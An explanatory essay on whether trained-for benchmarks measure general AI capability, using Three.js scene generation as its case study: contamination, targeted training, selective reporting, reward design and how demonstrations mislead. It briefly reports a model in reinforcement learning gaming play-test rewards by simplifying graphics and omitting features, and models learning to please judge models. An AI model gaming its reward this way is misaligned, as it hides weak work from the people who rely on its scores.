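# Whether benchmarks that developers train for measure general capability: the case of Three.js code

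## What is a trained-for benchmark, and what would general capability mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. It may consist of a thousand school mathematics problems scored by the number of exact answers, or of programming tasks whose solutions are run against tests. Developers publish their models' scores, and buyers and journalists use them to rank the models, so developers have good reason to train models on the tasks in a benchmark. A trained-for benchmark is one for which a developer has done this. A high score on it may come from broad ability, practice at one kind of task, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

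A demonstration is looser than a benchmark. It consists of one or a few outputs that someone shows the public as a sign of what a model can do. A popular kind is a 3D scene or small game that runs in a web browser and that the model writes with Three.js, a JavaScript library for interactive 3D graphics.

Early benchmarks tested samples of the specific job a system was meant to do. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the 1960s, when reports on standard computing jobs helped buyers choose between machines, and then to the speech recognition and machine translation contests of the 1980s, in which every entrant trained on the same data and a referee scored the results. Later collections such as GLUE, a set of language exercises, came with the larger claim that success on them marked progress towards general language understanding.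 Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful but argue that no dataset can support that claim, because every dataset is finite and specific.

If they are right, nobody can infer general capability from one benchmark. General capability can still be usefully defined as the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones the developer did not prepare the model for. Specialised competence is real skill at one kind of task that may not extend to others.

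### What a Three.js program contains

Browsers usually draw 3D graphics through WebGL, a low-level system that handles only points, lines and triangles. Three.js adds the scenes, lights, shadows and materials that a programmer would otherwise have to write by hand, as three.js' *Fundamentals*, the opening article of the library's manual, explains. A complete program can be short. This one shows a red ball bobbing up and down:

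```js
const scene = new THREE.Scene();
const camera = new THREE.PerspectiveCamera(60, 16 / 9, 0.1, 100);
camera.position.z = 5;

const ball = new THREE.Mesh(
  new THREE.SphereGeometry(1),
  new THREE.MeshPhongMaterial({ color: "red" })
);
const lamp = new THREE.DirectionalLight("white", 3);
lamp.position.set(2, 3, 4);
scene.add(ball, lamp);

const renderer = new THREE.WebGLRenderer();
renderer.setSize(960, 540);
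document.body.append(renderer.domElement);

function draw(ms) {
  ball.position.y = Math.sin(ms / 500);
  renderer.render(scene, camera);
  requestAnimationFrame(draw);
}
requestAnimationFrame(draw);
```

The scene contains everything visible. The camera has a 60-degree vertical field of view, and the third line moves it five units back from the centre because otherwise it would sit inside the ball and show nothing. The ball is a mesh, which joins a shape (the geometry) to a surface (the material). This material responds to light, so without a lamp the ball would be black. The renderer turns the camera's view of the scene into a flat picture. The last function is the loop, which moves the ball a little, draws the picture and schedules itself to run again for the next frame.

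A game or a model city needs many more objects and rules, but this basic structure hardly changes from one program to the next, which makes Three.js easy to practise.

### Where a developer chooses the data

A developer can supply such practice at three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet fit for practical use. At this stage, the developer mostly chooses the proportions of the training text, such as how much of it is code.

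Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict tokens, but now it predicts those of the answer, given the request. A developer who wants better Three.js scenes can add to this set requests for scenes, paired with programs that draw them well.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker can be automatic when the result is verifiable, such as whether a program passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this stage "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Some developers also train on human preferences, or on a model's predictions of them. The same book rates this method as good for shaping taste and poor for correctness.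 The distinction matters for Three.js because the output is a picture produced by a program.

A model's earlier training data limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same training recipe greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to extra training on selected mathematics and code, a now-common intermediate stage that only the Qwen model had gone through. Preparation for a kind of task can thus begin well before anyone gives the model that task.

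### Four ways a score can rise

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers, exact or reworded, in the training data. A clear case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that each leading model the company probed, from three developers, could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some tasks. In one task, a hidden test required a parameter that the problem statement did not call for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

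Reworded copies are harder to catch. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problems as benchmarks in different words. They found at least one for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for about 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

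Their next experiment shows that contamination can be hard to separate from legitimate learning. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not change, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. The model could not have recalled the unseen MuSR questions, so it had learned how to do questions of that kind.

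A developer can get that effect without a leak through targeted training, which uses tasks chosen because they resemble a known benchmark or demonstration, but not its actual answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this for Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

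Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, distinguish two kinds of test preparation in schools, leaving cheating aside. Reallocation moves teaching time towards topics the test covers. Coaching exploits details that matter only on the test, as when a preparation book tells pupils to memorise the 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 triangles because examiners like whole-number answers. A developer who adds thousands of varied Three.js tasks to training is reallocating, while one who drills the model on a single famous prompt is closer to coaching.

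Developers can tune the test set-up without changing the model. On programming tasks, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Adjusting the scaffold to get the highest score on one test may bring no benefit elsewhere.

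The remaining way is to show only the best outputs. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private model variants that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena before its Llama 4 release. The site did not require developers to publish every result. Reporting only the best result raises the score even if the variants are equally good. If their scores are normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 can be expected to be about 3.7 points above that average. Demonstrations are even more open to this kind of selection, because outsiders don't know how many attempts came before the one shown.

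These problems do not mean that developers generally invent their scores. Epoch AI ran eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found no significant difference between its results and the developers' figures for any of them. For GPT-5, the developer reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This is good evidence against selective reporting on this test. The comparison is little help in detecting contamination or targeted training, because Epoch AI ran the same trained models. Cheating during a test, such as by tampering with the scoring program, is a separate problem from all four.

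### Splitting a score into parts

A simple piece of accounting keeps these effects apart:

observed score = general ability as this test draws on it + preparation specific to this test + error

This idea comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that most AI evaluations assume this model without stating it, and that it fits AI badly. Models respond systematically to the wording of a question, the settings and the context, so Jo and Wilson add a separate term for each. Preparation is another systematic effect that can be represented by its own term.

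Take two invented models that tie on a Three.js test and then sit a database programming test for which neither developer prepared.

| Test and model | General ability | Preparation | Error | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three.js, Model A | 74 | 5 | +1 | 80 |
| Three.js, Model B | 58 | 23 | −1 | 80 |
| Databases, Model A | 70 | 0 | −2 | 68 |
| Databases, Model B | 55 | 0 | +1 | 56 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The models look equal on the Three.js test alone, and repeating it would not help, because repetition averages out the error but does not remove the effect of preparation. The database test shows a gap of 12 points, near the true difference of 15.

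Contamination, targeted training and a tuned set-up all belong in the preparation column. Selecting the best result belongs in the error column, because it favors lucky results. Errors can also come from faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because the tests reject correct programs and some because they pass incomplete ones. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation.

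The sum is a simplification. Scores stop at 100, so the parts cannot always add up this way. Training on Three.js may also improve a model's work on other tasks (called transfer), in which case some of the benefit belongs under general ability. Model B's 23 points may come from remembered answers, in which case its score will fall towards 58 on new Three.js requests. If they come from skill instead, its score will stay near 80, and someone who wants browser scenes will have no reason to prefer A.

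Much of the disagreement over trained-for benchmarks is about how much of a score the middle column accounts for, and whether that part should count as capability. Sceptics think it accounts for most of an impressive result. Others reply that general ability still largely determines which models score higher. A third view is that a trained skill is a capability like any other and shouldn't be discounted because it was trained.

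Koretz and Béguin offer a way to decide when a score should be discounted. They treat a score as a function of many elements of performance. An element's test weight is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element, or how much the score changes when the element improves slightly. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Preparation inflates a score when it improves the heavily tested elements but not others that matter to the conclusion. Model B's score of 80 can therefore be sound evidence that it writes good Three.js code while overstating how good a programmer it is.

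### Construct validity

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to this. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then used a keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to select 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored.

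Of the articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available data and a further 27.0% took some of them from it.

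These figures describe what authors reported, and a benchmark can measure well even if its paper contains no argument that it does. Coding the articles also took some judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems scored by exact match, and it shows how validity depends on the claim. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful when people treat the results as evidence of "logical reasoning". Claims based on a Three.js test can be stretched in the same way, from browser graphics to programming to intelligence, while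 the tasks stay the same. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark becomes a worse measure even if nothing leaks, because researchers keep the methods that happen to score well on it.

One way to check whether benchmarks measure what their labels say is to compare how they rank models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capabilities such as reasoning or knowledge. If the labels were accurate, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often, however, the rankings agreed about as well across labels as within them. A broad ability that affects all the scores would produce this pattern, so the result gives some support to researchers who pool many benchmarks into one estimate. But developers could also produce it by preparing for every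 well-known test at once. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

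## How are models trained to write Three.js scenes, and how much do their scores rise?

Commercial developers publish little about how they train models to write graphics code, so the most detailed evidence comes from a research project. *3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that produces practice tasks with worked solutions. The researchers, who work at Dots Studio, part of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, released the tasks and solutions and measured how much two models improved after training on them. The tasks use either Three.js or Blender, a 3D modelling program that Python scripts can control.

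### From a line of text to a training example

The system starts from prompts that people wrote for image generators, Wikipedia articles about physical things, and product descriptions from catalogues such as Amazon's. A language model discards entries that describe no concrete object and removes terms such as "8k" that only make sense for flat pictures. It sorts the rest into 56 categories, such as furniture, rail vehicles and rocks. The researchers then remove entries from large categories and add entries to small ones to reach a target mix, which they based partly on the 3D models available online and partly on the tasks in existing benchmarks.

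An image generator turns each short text into a reference picture, because a language model that expands the text alone tends to write repetitive requirements and leave the geometry vague. Given the picture, the model GPT-5.6-Terra specifies the scene's purpose, the parts it needs and their sizes. For Three.js tasks, it can add up to three interactive functions. It also writes a rubric, a list of marking criteria that is not shown to the model attempting the task.

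One Three.js task is to build a Baroque hall of mirrors 18 metres long, with six crystal chandeliers, twelve marble pilasters, a slider that moves the sun, buttons that move the camera, and mirror doors that swing open. Under the rubric, the chandeliers score zero if they are missing or are only glowing spheres, half a mark if there are fewer than six or they lack curved arms and crystal drops, and a full mark if all six hang in a row beneath the painted vault.

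Wang and colleagues then have an agent (a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results) attempt the task. Their agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writes code, opens the page in a browser, takes screenshots and corrects what looks wrong. The full record of this work, including the code, tool calls and what the agent saw, is called a trajectory. The trajectories in the final collection average about 1.1 million tokens and 414 tool calls.

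GPT-5.6-Terra is again the judge model, which scores another model's output. It gives each attempt up to five scores between 0 and 1, for resemblance to the picture, agreement with the written specification, working functions, stable display and general appearance. An attempt qualifies if no score is below 0.5 and the average is at least 0.6. The agent has up to six attempts at each task. The system collects two that qualify and keeps the better one.

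| Stage | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| All completed attempts, at 5,283 tasks | 13,312 |
| After removing any with a score below 0.5 | 10,923 |
| After removing averages below 0.6 and tasks without two qualifying attempts | 10,090 |
| After keeping the better attempt of each pair | 5,045 |

Of the 5,045 trajectories, 2,920 use Blender and 2,125 use Three.js. They include attempts at a hall of mirrors, which scored 0.885 on average. Fewer than a quarter of all attempts failed at the first two stages, so the agent could already do most of these tasks reasonably well. The system transfers a skill from one model to others that have less of it.

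Three specialists in 3D modelling checked the filter by reviewing 300 attempts without knowing its decisions. They agreed with 87% of its rejections, and the filter rejected 91% of the attempts they would have rejected.

### How much the scores rose

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the collection, one with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 27 billion. They tested both on three benchmarks. BlenderWorld requires complex Blender scenes, and 3DCodeBench requires single objects. The relevant part of P3D-Bench requires 3D models in Three.js, and its score is the average of a geometric comparison and a judge model's rating.

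| Model | BlenderWorld | P3D-Bench (Three.js) | 3DCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 7.16 | 31.93 | 46.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 57.91 | 43.22 | 67.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before | 53.02 | 51.63 | 71.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after | 70.13 | 57.56 | 72.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.58 | 55.79 | 71.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent they learned from | 76.08 | 60.48 | 73.80 |

On Three.js, the smaller model gained 11.29 points and the larger one gained 5.93. The smaller model gained 51 points on BlenderWorld, but that benchmark tests Blender, and the model started close to zero. Both models improved on both halves of the P3D-Bench score, including the geometric half, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from learning what the judge model scores highly.

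After one round of fine-tuning, the 27B model also passed Qwen3.8-Max, the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship of the same series, on the Three.js test. The flagship is nearly ninety times as large and had led by 4.16 points before the training. The result probably shows that the score responds strongly to this kind of fine-tuning, which the flagship had not had, rather than that the small model became more capable in general.

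How far training can make up for a weaker starting point evidently depends on the test. After training, the 9B model scored 8 points lower than the untrained 27B model on Three.js, but nearly 5 points higher on BlenderWorld.

The gains also depended on the training data. The researchers trained the same two models on BlendNet and Bioinspired3D, older collections that contain only Blender programs. Both collections raised both models' BlenderWorld scores by 1 to 11 points but lowered their Three.js scores by 2 to 4, even though both tools involve placing shapes, lights and cameras in space. The choice of software may not be the only reason for the decline, because the programs in these collections are also short, typically 36 to 59 lines, and come with no record of how they were developed.

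Training on 3DCodeVerse, a collection of about two million examples from several 3D programs, raised the 9B model's Three.js score by 5.11 points but lowered the 27B model's by 0.63. Both models scored higher when trained on the much smaller 3DCodeFactory collection, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number.

### What the models learned to do

Each Three.js trajectory contains a finished program and a record of the work that led to it. To find out which mattered more, Wang and colleagues removed the intermediate work from all 5,045 examples and trained the 27B model only on the requests and the final code. This raised its BlenderWorld score from 53.02 to 58.38, less than a third of the gain from training on the full trajectories, which raised it to 70.13. The full trajectories also contain far more text, which may explain part of the difference, and the researchers made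 this comparison only on BlenderWorld.

Training also changed how the model worked. On BlenderWorld tasks, with the same budget before and after training, the median number of turns rose from 85 to 160 and the amount of text the model produced nearly tripled. It inspected its own rendered images about three times as often, and first did so 13% of the way through the work instead of 31%. In one indoor scene, the untrained model stopped after making coarse stools and a simple lamp, while the trained model finished the room and its cabinets, then went back to refine the stools and the chandelier.

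The researchers trained another copy on randomly chosen attempts at the same tasks, without the quality filter. It used even more turns (178) but scored only 63.86, so working for longer was not enough by itself. Its tool calls failed more often than those of the copy trained on filtered attempts (7.8% against 4.3%), and more of its edits were repetitive (18.6% against 6.8%). Filtering made a smaller difference on Three.js, where the 27B model scored 55.31 without it and 57.56 with it.

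These findings suggest that much of the improvement comes from finishing the task and looking at the result early enough to fix it, not just from learning Three.js. Those habits could plausibly help a model build a spreadsheet or a database. But the model could also apply them only to 3D scenes, or acquiring them could make it worse at something else it used to do well.

A fourth benchmark, BlenderGym, tests edits to existing Blender scenes. Training cut the 27B model's overall image error on it by 38%, although none of the training tasks was a scene edit of that kind. On 100 new tasks from the system that made the training data, the trained 27B model beat its untrained version 87 times, tied 10 times and lost 3 times, according to the same automatic judging. Both results show skill that extends to new 3D tasks, but the study has no test outside 3D work, so it cannot show whether general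 capability rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Why this is targeted training and not contamination

Wang and colleagues compared the texts and reference pictures in their collection with all four public benchmarks and removed the close matches. Such filters can miss reworded copies, but a few leftover duplicates could hardly produce gains of this size. The tasks in 3DCodeFactory also began as image prompts and product descriptions rather than benchmark questions. The results on the 100 new tasks further suggest that the model can apply its skill to requests it has not seen before.

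The training was nonetheless aimed at the benchmarks. The paper names BlenderWorld and 3DCodeBench among the new tests for agents, and identifies the shortage of training data matching such tasks as the problem to solve. The mix of subjects takes account of what benchmarks contain, and the training tasks have the same form as the benchmark tasks, with a request, a set of tools and a scene to deliver. In Koretz and Béguin's terms, this is closer to reallocation than to coaching.

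Wang and colleagues' training accounts for about 6 of the 27B model's 57.56 points on P3D-Bench. The total effect of 3D training is at least that large and may be larger, because the model may already have had some, and only Qwen's developer knows how much.

### Learning from scores

Fine-tuning on trajectories teaches a model to imitate another, and neither trained model matched the one it imitated on any of the three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on imitation, so it isn't inherently limited by another model's performance. But it requires scoring scenes that move and respond to a player, which is hard.

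*WebVibe* (2026), which describes a method for generating interactive websites, uses a simple formula:

R = g × (0.5F + 0.5V)

Here g is 1 if the page displays without errors and 0 otherwise. F is the fraction of functional checks that pass, such as whether a button opens the right panel, and V is a judge model's rating of how closely the page resembles a reference. A page that displays without errors, passes 8 of 10 checks and gets a visual rating of 0.6 scores 0.70 overall. A page that fails to display scores 0, even if the rest of its code is good.

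A common training method called GRPO then compares several attempts at the same request with each other, so no human has to write a correct answer. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0. Their average is 0.40 and their standard deviation is about 0.255, so the results are roughly +1.2, +0.4, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the first attempt's code more likely, leaves the third's about as likely as before, and makes the last's less likely.

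*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to small browser games. Its system, WebCatalyst, has an agent play each game with a mouse and keyboard. A judge model scores the result of each action, and a final judgement combines these scores into a mark out of 100. The browser also records which functions ran during successful actions, so that training can give more credit to the code in those functions.

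When the researchers scored games only by play-testing, the model could earn high marks by simplifying the graphics and leaving out features, because a simpler game has fewer things that can go wrong. They therefore had a stronger model build a reference version of each game and subtracted points when the trained model's version looked clearly worse.

After training on fewer than 1,000 requests collected from Reddit, most of them for games, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters improved from 68.8 to 75.3 on the mini-games in a benchmark called Cookie-Bench. Its accuracy on WebGen-Bench, which tests ordinary web pages, rose from 48.8% to 56.9%. The second gain is more interesting because few of the training requests were for such pages. But web pages are closely related to the games, since both use the same languages and the same browser, and the benchmarks don't include any less similar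 tasks.

In these studies, scores mostly rose by 6 to 11 points where the model already had some competence, and by much more where it had almost none. This is a rough range from a handful of open models, none at the frontier. A leading model may have less to gain because it has already had similar training.

### When the wording changes

A hobby-sized project called visp gives a glimpse of how narrow such a skill can be. It adapts an existing model to Three.js, and its maker tested it on two sets of 12 prompts. The first set has the structured form of a benchmark and covers visual effects, repairs to faulty code and speed. The second uses casual language. visp's *Model Performance Stats* gives these results:

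| Prompts | Strict passes, original model | Strict passes, visp | Average score, visp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-shaped | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 83.19% |
| Casually worded | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 43.73% |

The maker concludes that visp learned "the project's expected Three.js patterns" but is not yet a reliable general assistant for the library. Small changes in wording led it to miss details, write code with errors or fall back on generic programs.

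With only 12 prompts in each set, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Seven passes out of 12 are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%, and one pass with a rate from almost zero to 38%. If the two sets were equally hard for visp, a gap at least this large would still appear about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. The casual set includes whole games and scenes, which the structured set does not, and visp may have struggled with those tasks however they were worded. A better test would use the same tasks in both styles.

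### What developers disclose

The technical reports of large developers rarely allow this kind of analysis. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists "frontend and backend engineering code" among its fine-tuning data (the front end is the part of a website that users see) but gives no quantities. It describes targeted training more openly for a different kind of task, recall in long conversations. To strengthen this recall, Z.ai added training data resembling MRCR, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model must retrieve one item from among many similar ones in a long conversation, and created several variants of it.

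Moonshot, another Chinese developer, advertises visual programming but describes the training for it less fully. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists generating code from images and videos among the model's leading results. The visual tasks it lists for reinforcement learning are locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems that include pictures. None of these tasks involves building a web page, though skill at them may well help a model check one.

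The model's successor, K3, launched in July 2026. Kimi (2026) demonstrated it with an open world made with Three.js, which has forests, snowy mountains, changing weather and a rider on a horse. Kimi says K3 uses live screenshots to improve games, web pages and engineering designs, but acknowledges that the terrain data and the animated rider and horse came from outside the model's own code. The results table on the launch page includes no public benchmark devoted to 3D scenes, so the demonstration is the page's only evidence of how well K3 builds them.

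When Kimi K3 launched, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that Moonshot had not disclosed its training datasets or methods. Moonshot later published the model's weights and, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, explained how it had collected its data but did not release the data. Nobody outside the company can therefore count the Three.js tasks K3 was trained on. K3 may have been trained heavily on them, or it may owe the open world it built mostly to broader training.

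Research papers describe the training methods more explicitly. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) includes the instructions for turning vague ideas into reinforcement learning tasks, which list browser games and 3D scenes among the categories. *GAMEGO* (2026) uses artificial trajectories to train agents to develop games, much as 3DCodeFactory does for scenes. These methods are therefore public, and any developer could use them, whether or not a given company has.

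### Why developers choose these tasks

One reason to train models on these tasks is that people want the results. The requests in WebCatalyst came from Reddit, where users had asked for games without any benchmark in mind. Kimi's developer says it built its internal tests of office work from recurring patterns in how people use its agents, and a developer could choose training tasks the same way. Training for popular requests looks suspicious only if someone then presents the results as evidence of how well the model handles other requests.

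Developers probably also train models on 3D scenes for publicity, though they do not say so. A visitor with no technical knowledge can judge a 3D world in seconds but cannot see whether a database has been repaired. Launch materials show similarly visual work, such as the complete shopping website and the web page rebuilt from a screenshot in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report on a Z.ai model that works with images. Companies that show such work at launch probably train their models on it first.

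The third reason is that a computer can do much of the marking. A browser can run a page thousands of times, press its buttons and report errors without a human reviewer. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to produce slides and interactive lessons, scoring still takes up most of reinforcement learning's running time, because every page must load and respond before it can be marked. Even so, automated marking costs far less than paying people to try each page.

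In his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a general argument against trusting benchmarks. By then, he explained in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), reinforcement learning from automatically checked, or "verifiable", rewards had become a standard stage of training. Benchmarks, he wrote, are "almost by construction verifiable environments". Anything with a fixed task and an automatic score can be used for training, or as a pattern for making artificial examples. Teams at AI laboratories therefore build practice tasks close to the benchmarks, and Karpathy called this kind of training on the test set "a new art form". Models become very good at such tasks without improving to the same degree elsewhere.

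3DCodeFactory fits this description well. Its developers saw new benchmarks appear, found no matching training data, and built a system to supply it. However, Karpathy offers no measurements, so his argument doesn't establish how large the effect is. *AI in 2025*, an online review of the same year, is more cautious and describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real general improvement, hidden contamination, and preparation for tests or popular uses.

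The argument also applies less well to Three.js than to mathematics. A program can verify that a scene loads and that a door opens when clicked, but whether the hall of mirrors looks right is a matter of judgement. The training systems above leave that judgement to another model, and the model in training can learn to produce scenes that the judging model rates highly but a human visitor would not like.

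## What does a Three.js demonstration show about the program behind it?

In August 2026 Andrej Karpathy posted a 3D scene, based on the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had written in Three.js. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that the model worked for about two hours, on a budget of one million tokens (about $10), and wrote 5,500 lines of code. The model placed and animated the objects itself, and the audio company ElevenLabs supplied the sound.

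Karpathy has worked at Anthropic since May 2026, so he was showing his employer's model, but he did not oversell it. Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes him calling the scene "kind of janky but fun", and he regards the exercise as an informal test rather than a benchmark. He published the source code, so anyone can run the scene and look for faults. Some faults arose because the model could not watch its own animation and had to check it through screenshots.

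Most people see a demonstration only as a picture or a short video and never open the code. They have to guess how typical the demonstration is of the model's work and whether the program does what it appears to do.

### Minecraft from one prompt

A popular test of this kind is to ask a model to recreate Minecraft from a single prompt. *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (Kobsik, 2026) describes a version by Opus 5 with an endless world, 15 kinds of landscape, two modes of play, and textures and sounds generated entirely by code. Making it took 25 million tokens, 25 times Karpathy's budget, so a single prompt can lead to a lot of work.

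Critics complain that such a test measures how well developers prepared for it. Minecraft is a fixed and famous target, and developers have weeks between releases to work on it. The prompt is also less demanding than it seems, because the word "Minecraft" stands for thousands of design decisions that other people made and described in public. A good clone is therefore weak evidence that the model can design a game or follow an unfamiliar specification.

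The complaint is plausible because practice on 3D scenes raises scores on similar tasks, but it doesn't establish how much practice contributed to any particular clone.

Some 3D skill does extend beyond familiar tools. In *VoxelCodeBench*, Zheng and Bordes (2026) had eight models build shapes through a program whose source code is not public. The models were given only short descriptions of its functions and a few examples. Getting code to run was far easier than getting the objects right, but GPT-5 still produced the correct shape in 87.9% of cases, and it is very unlikely to have memorised solutions for that tool. However, the tasks were much simpler than building a game, and many involved only a single object.

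### How many attempts came before

If one attempt in five produces a scene good enough to show, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of at least one success in ten |
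|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

A viewer who sees one success therefore can't infer the one-in-five rate from it. Over ten attempts, a model that always succeeds is certain to produce something worth posting, and the one-in-five model has an 89% chance of doing so, so seeing a good scene favours the better model by only 1.12 to 1. If the person had promised in advance to post the first attempt, good or bad, a good scene would favour the better model by five to one.

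Shared demonstrations can make a model look more reliable than it is, even if nobody cheats. If a hundred people each try the prompt once and share only good results, a model that succeeds one time in five will produce about twenty impressive scenes, and the other eighty or so attempts will go unseen. Karpathy openly described the faults in his scene, which suggests that he did not search hard for a flattering one, but most posts give no such clue.

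Comparisons between models can have the same problem. Kobsik describes one user who gave three models the same prompt for a Roman siege weapon and found Opus 5's version by far the fullest. Using one prompt makes the comparison fairer, but only if each model gets the same number of attempts. If two models each succeed one time in five, and one gets ten attempts while the other gets one, there is a 71% chance that only the first will produce a good scene. Kobsik points out that these informal tests don't control the number of attempts and have no standard tasks or rating scale.

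Publishing every attempt would remove the selection bias, but estimating the success rate precisely would take many attempts. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### What a picture leaves out

The red ball in the sample Three.js program moves exactly like a weight on a spring, so nobody could tell from a video whether the program simulates a spring or just follows a formula. The difference appears when someone puts a floor in the ball's path. The ball goes straight through it because the program has no rule about floors.

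Automatic checks can miss this too. A testing program can inspect the browser's tree of the elements on a web page, such as buttons and headings. But Three.js draws the entire 3D world inside one element, the canvas, so the tree contains nothing about the ball.

*WorldCoder-Bench* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, avoids the problem by having each program expose its own state. Its 2,026 tasks cover simulations, visual effects and applications such as games. Each task requires the model to write code that keeps a set of named values up to date while the scene runs. A testing program then opens the page, performs scripted actions such as key presses, and records the values before and after each one. Experts wrote hidden rules for how the values should change.

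One task is a basketball game. The player holds the spacebar for up to two seconds to build power from 0 to 20, sets the angle with the arrow keys and presses Enter to throw. The program must report the power, the angle, the ball's position and speed, and the score. A test could hold the spacebar for one second and check that the power is about 10, which no screenshot of the court would show. To make sure the checks were strict enough, the researchers damaged working programs, for example by altering a physical constant, and revised or dropped the checks that missed the damage.

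Nine models attempted a core set of 205 tasks, which the researchers had selected for difficulty. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 27.8%, and scored 42.1% on a broader set of 1,621 tasks. Its programs for the core tasks passed 66% of the checks that a requested feature was present, but only 26% of the checks on what happened after an action. Nine of these 205 programs passed every check.

Lu and colleagues then compared these scores with three ways of judging the same programs from outside. In the table, weak programs scored below 30% on the hidden rules. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two methods put the programs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

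| Method | All programs passed | Weak programs passed | Rank correlation with hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the page's elements | 32.6% | 33.7% | −0.02 |
| Judge model looking at screenshots | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.07 |
| Agent that tries the page and reads its code | 49.7% | 45.6% | 0.11 |

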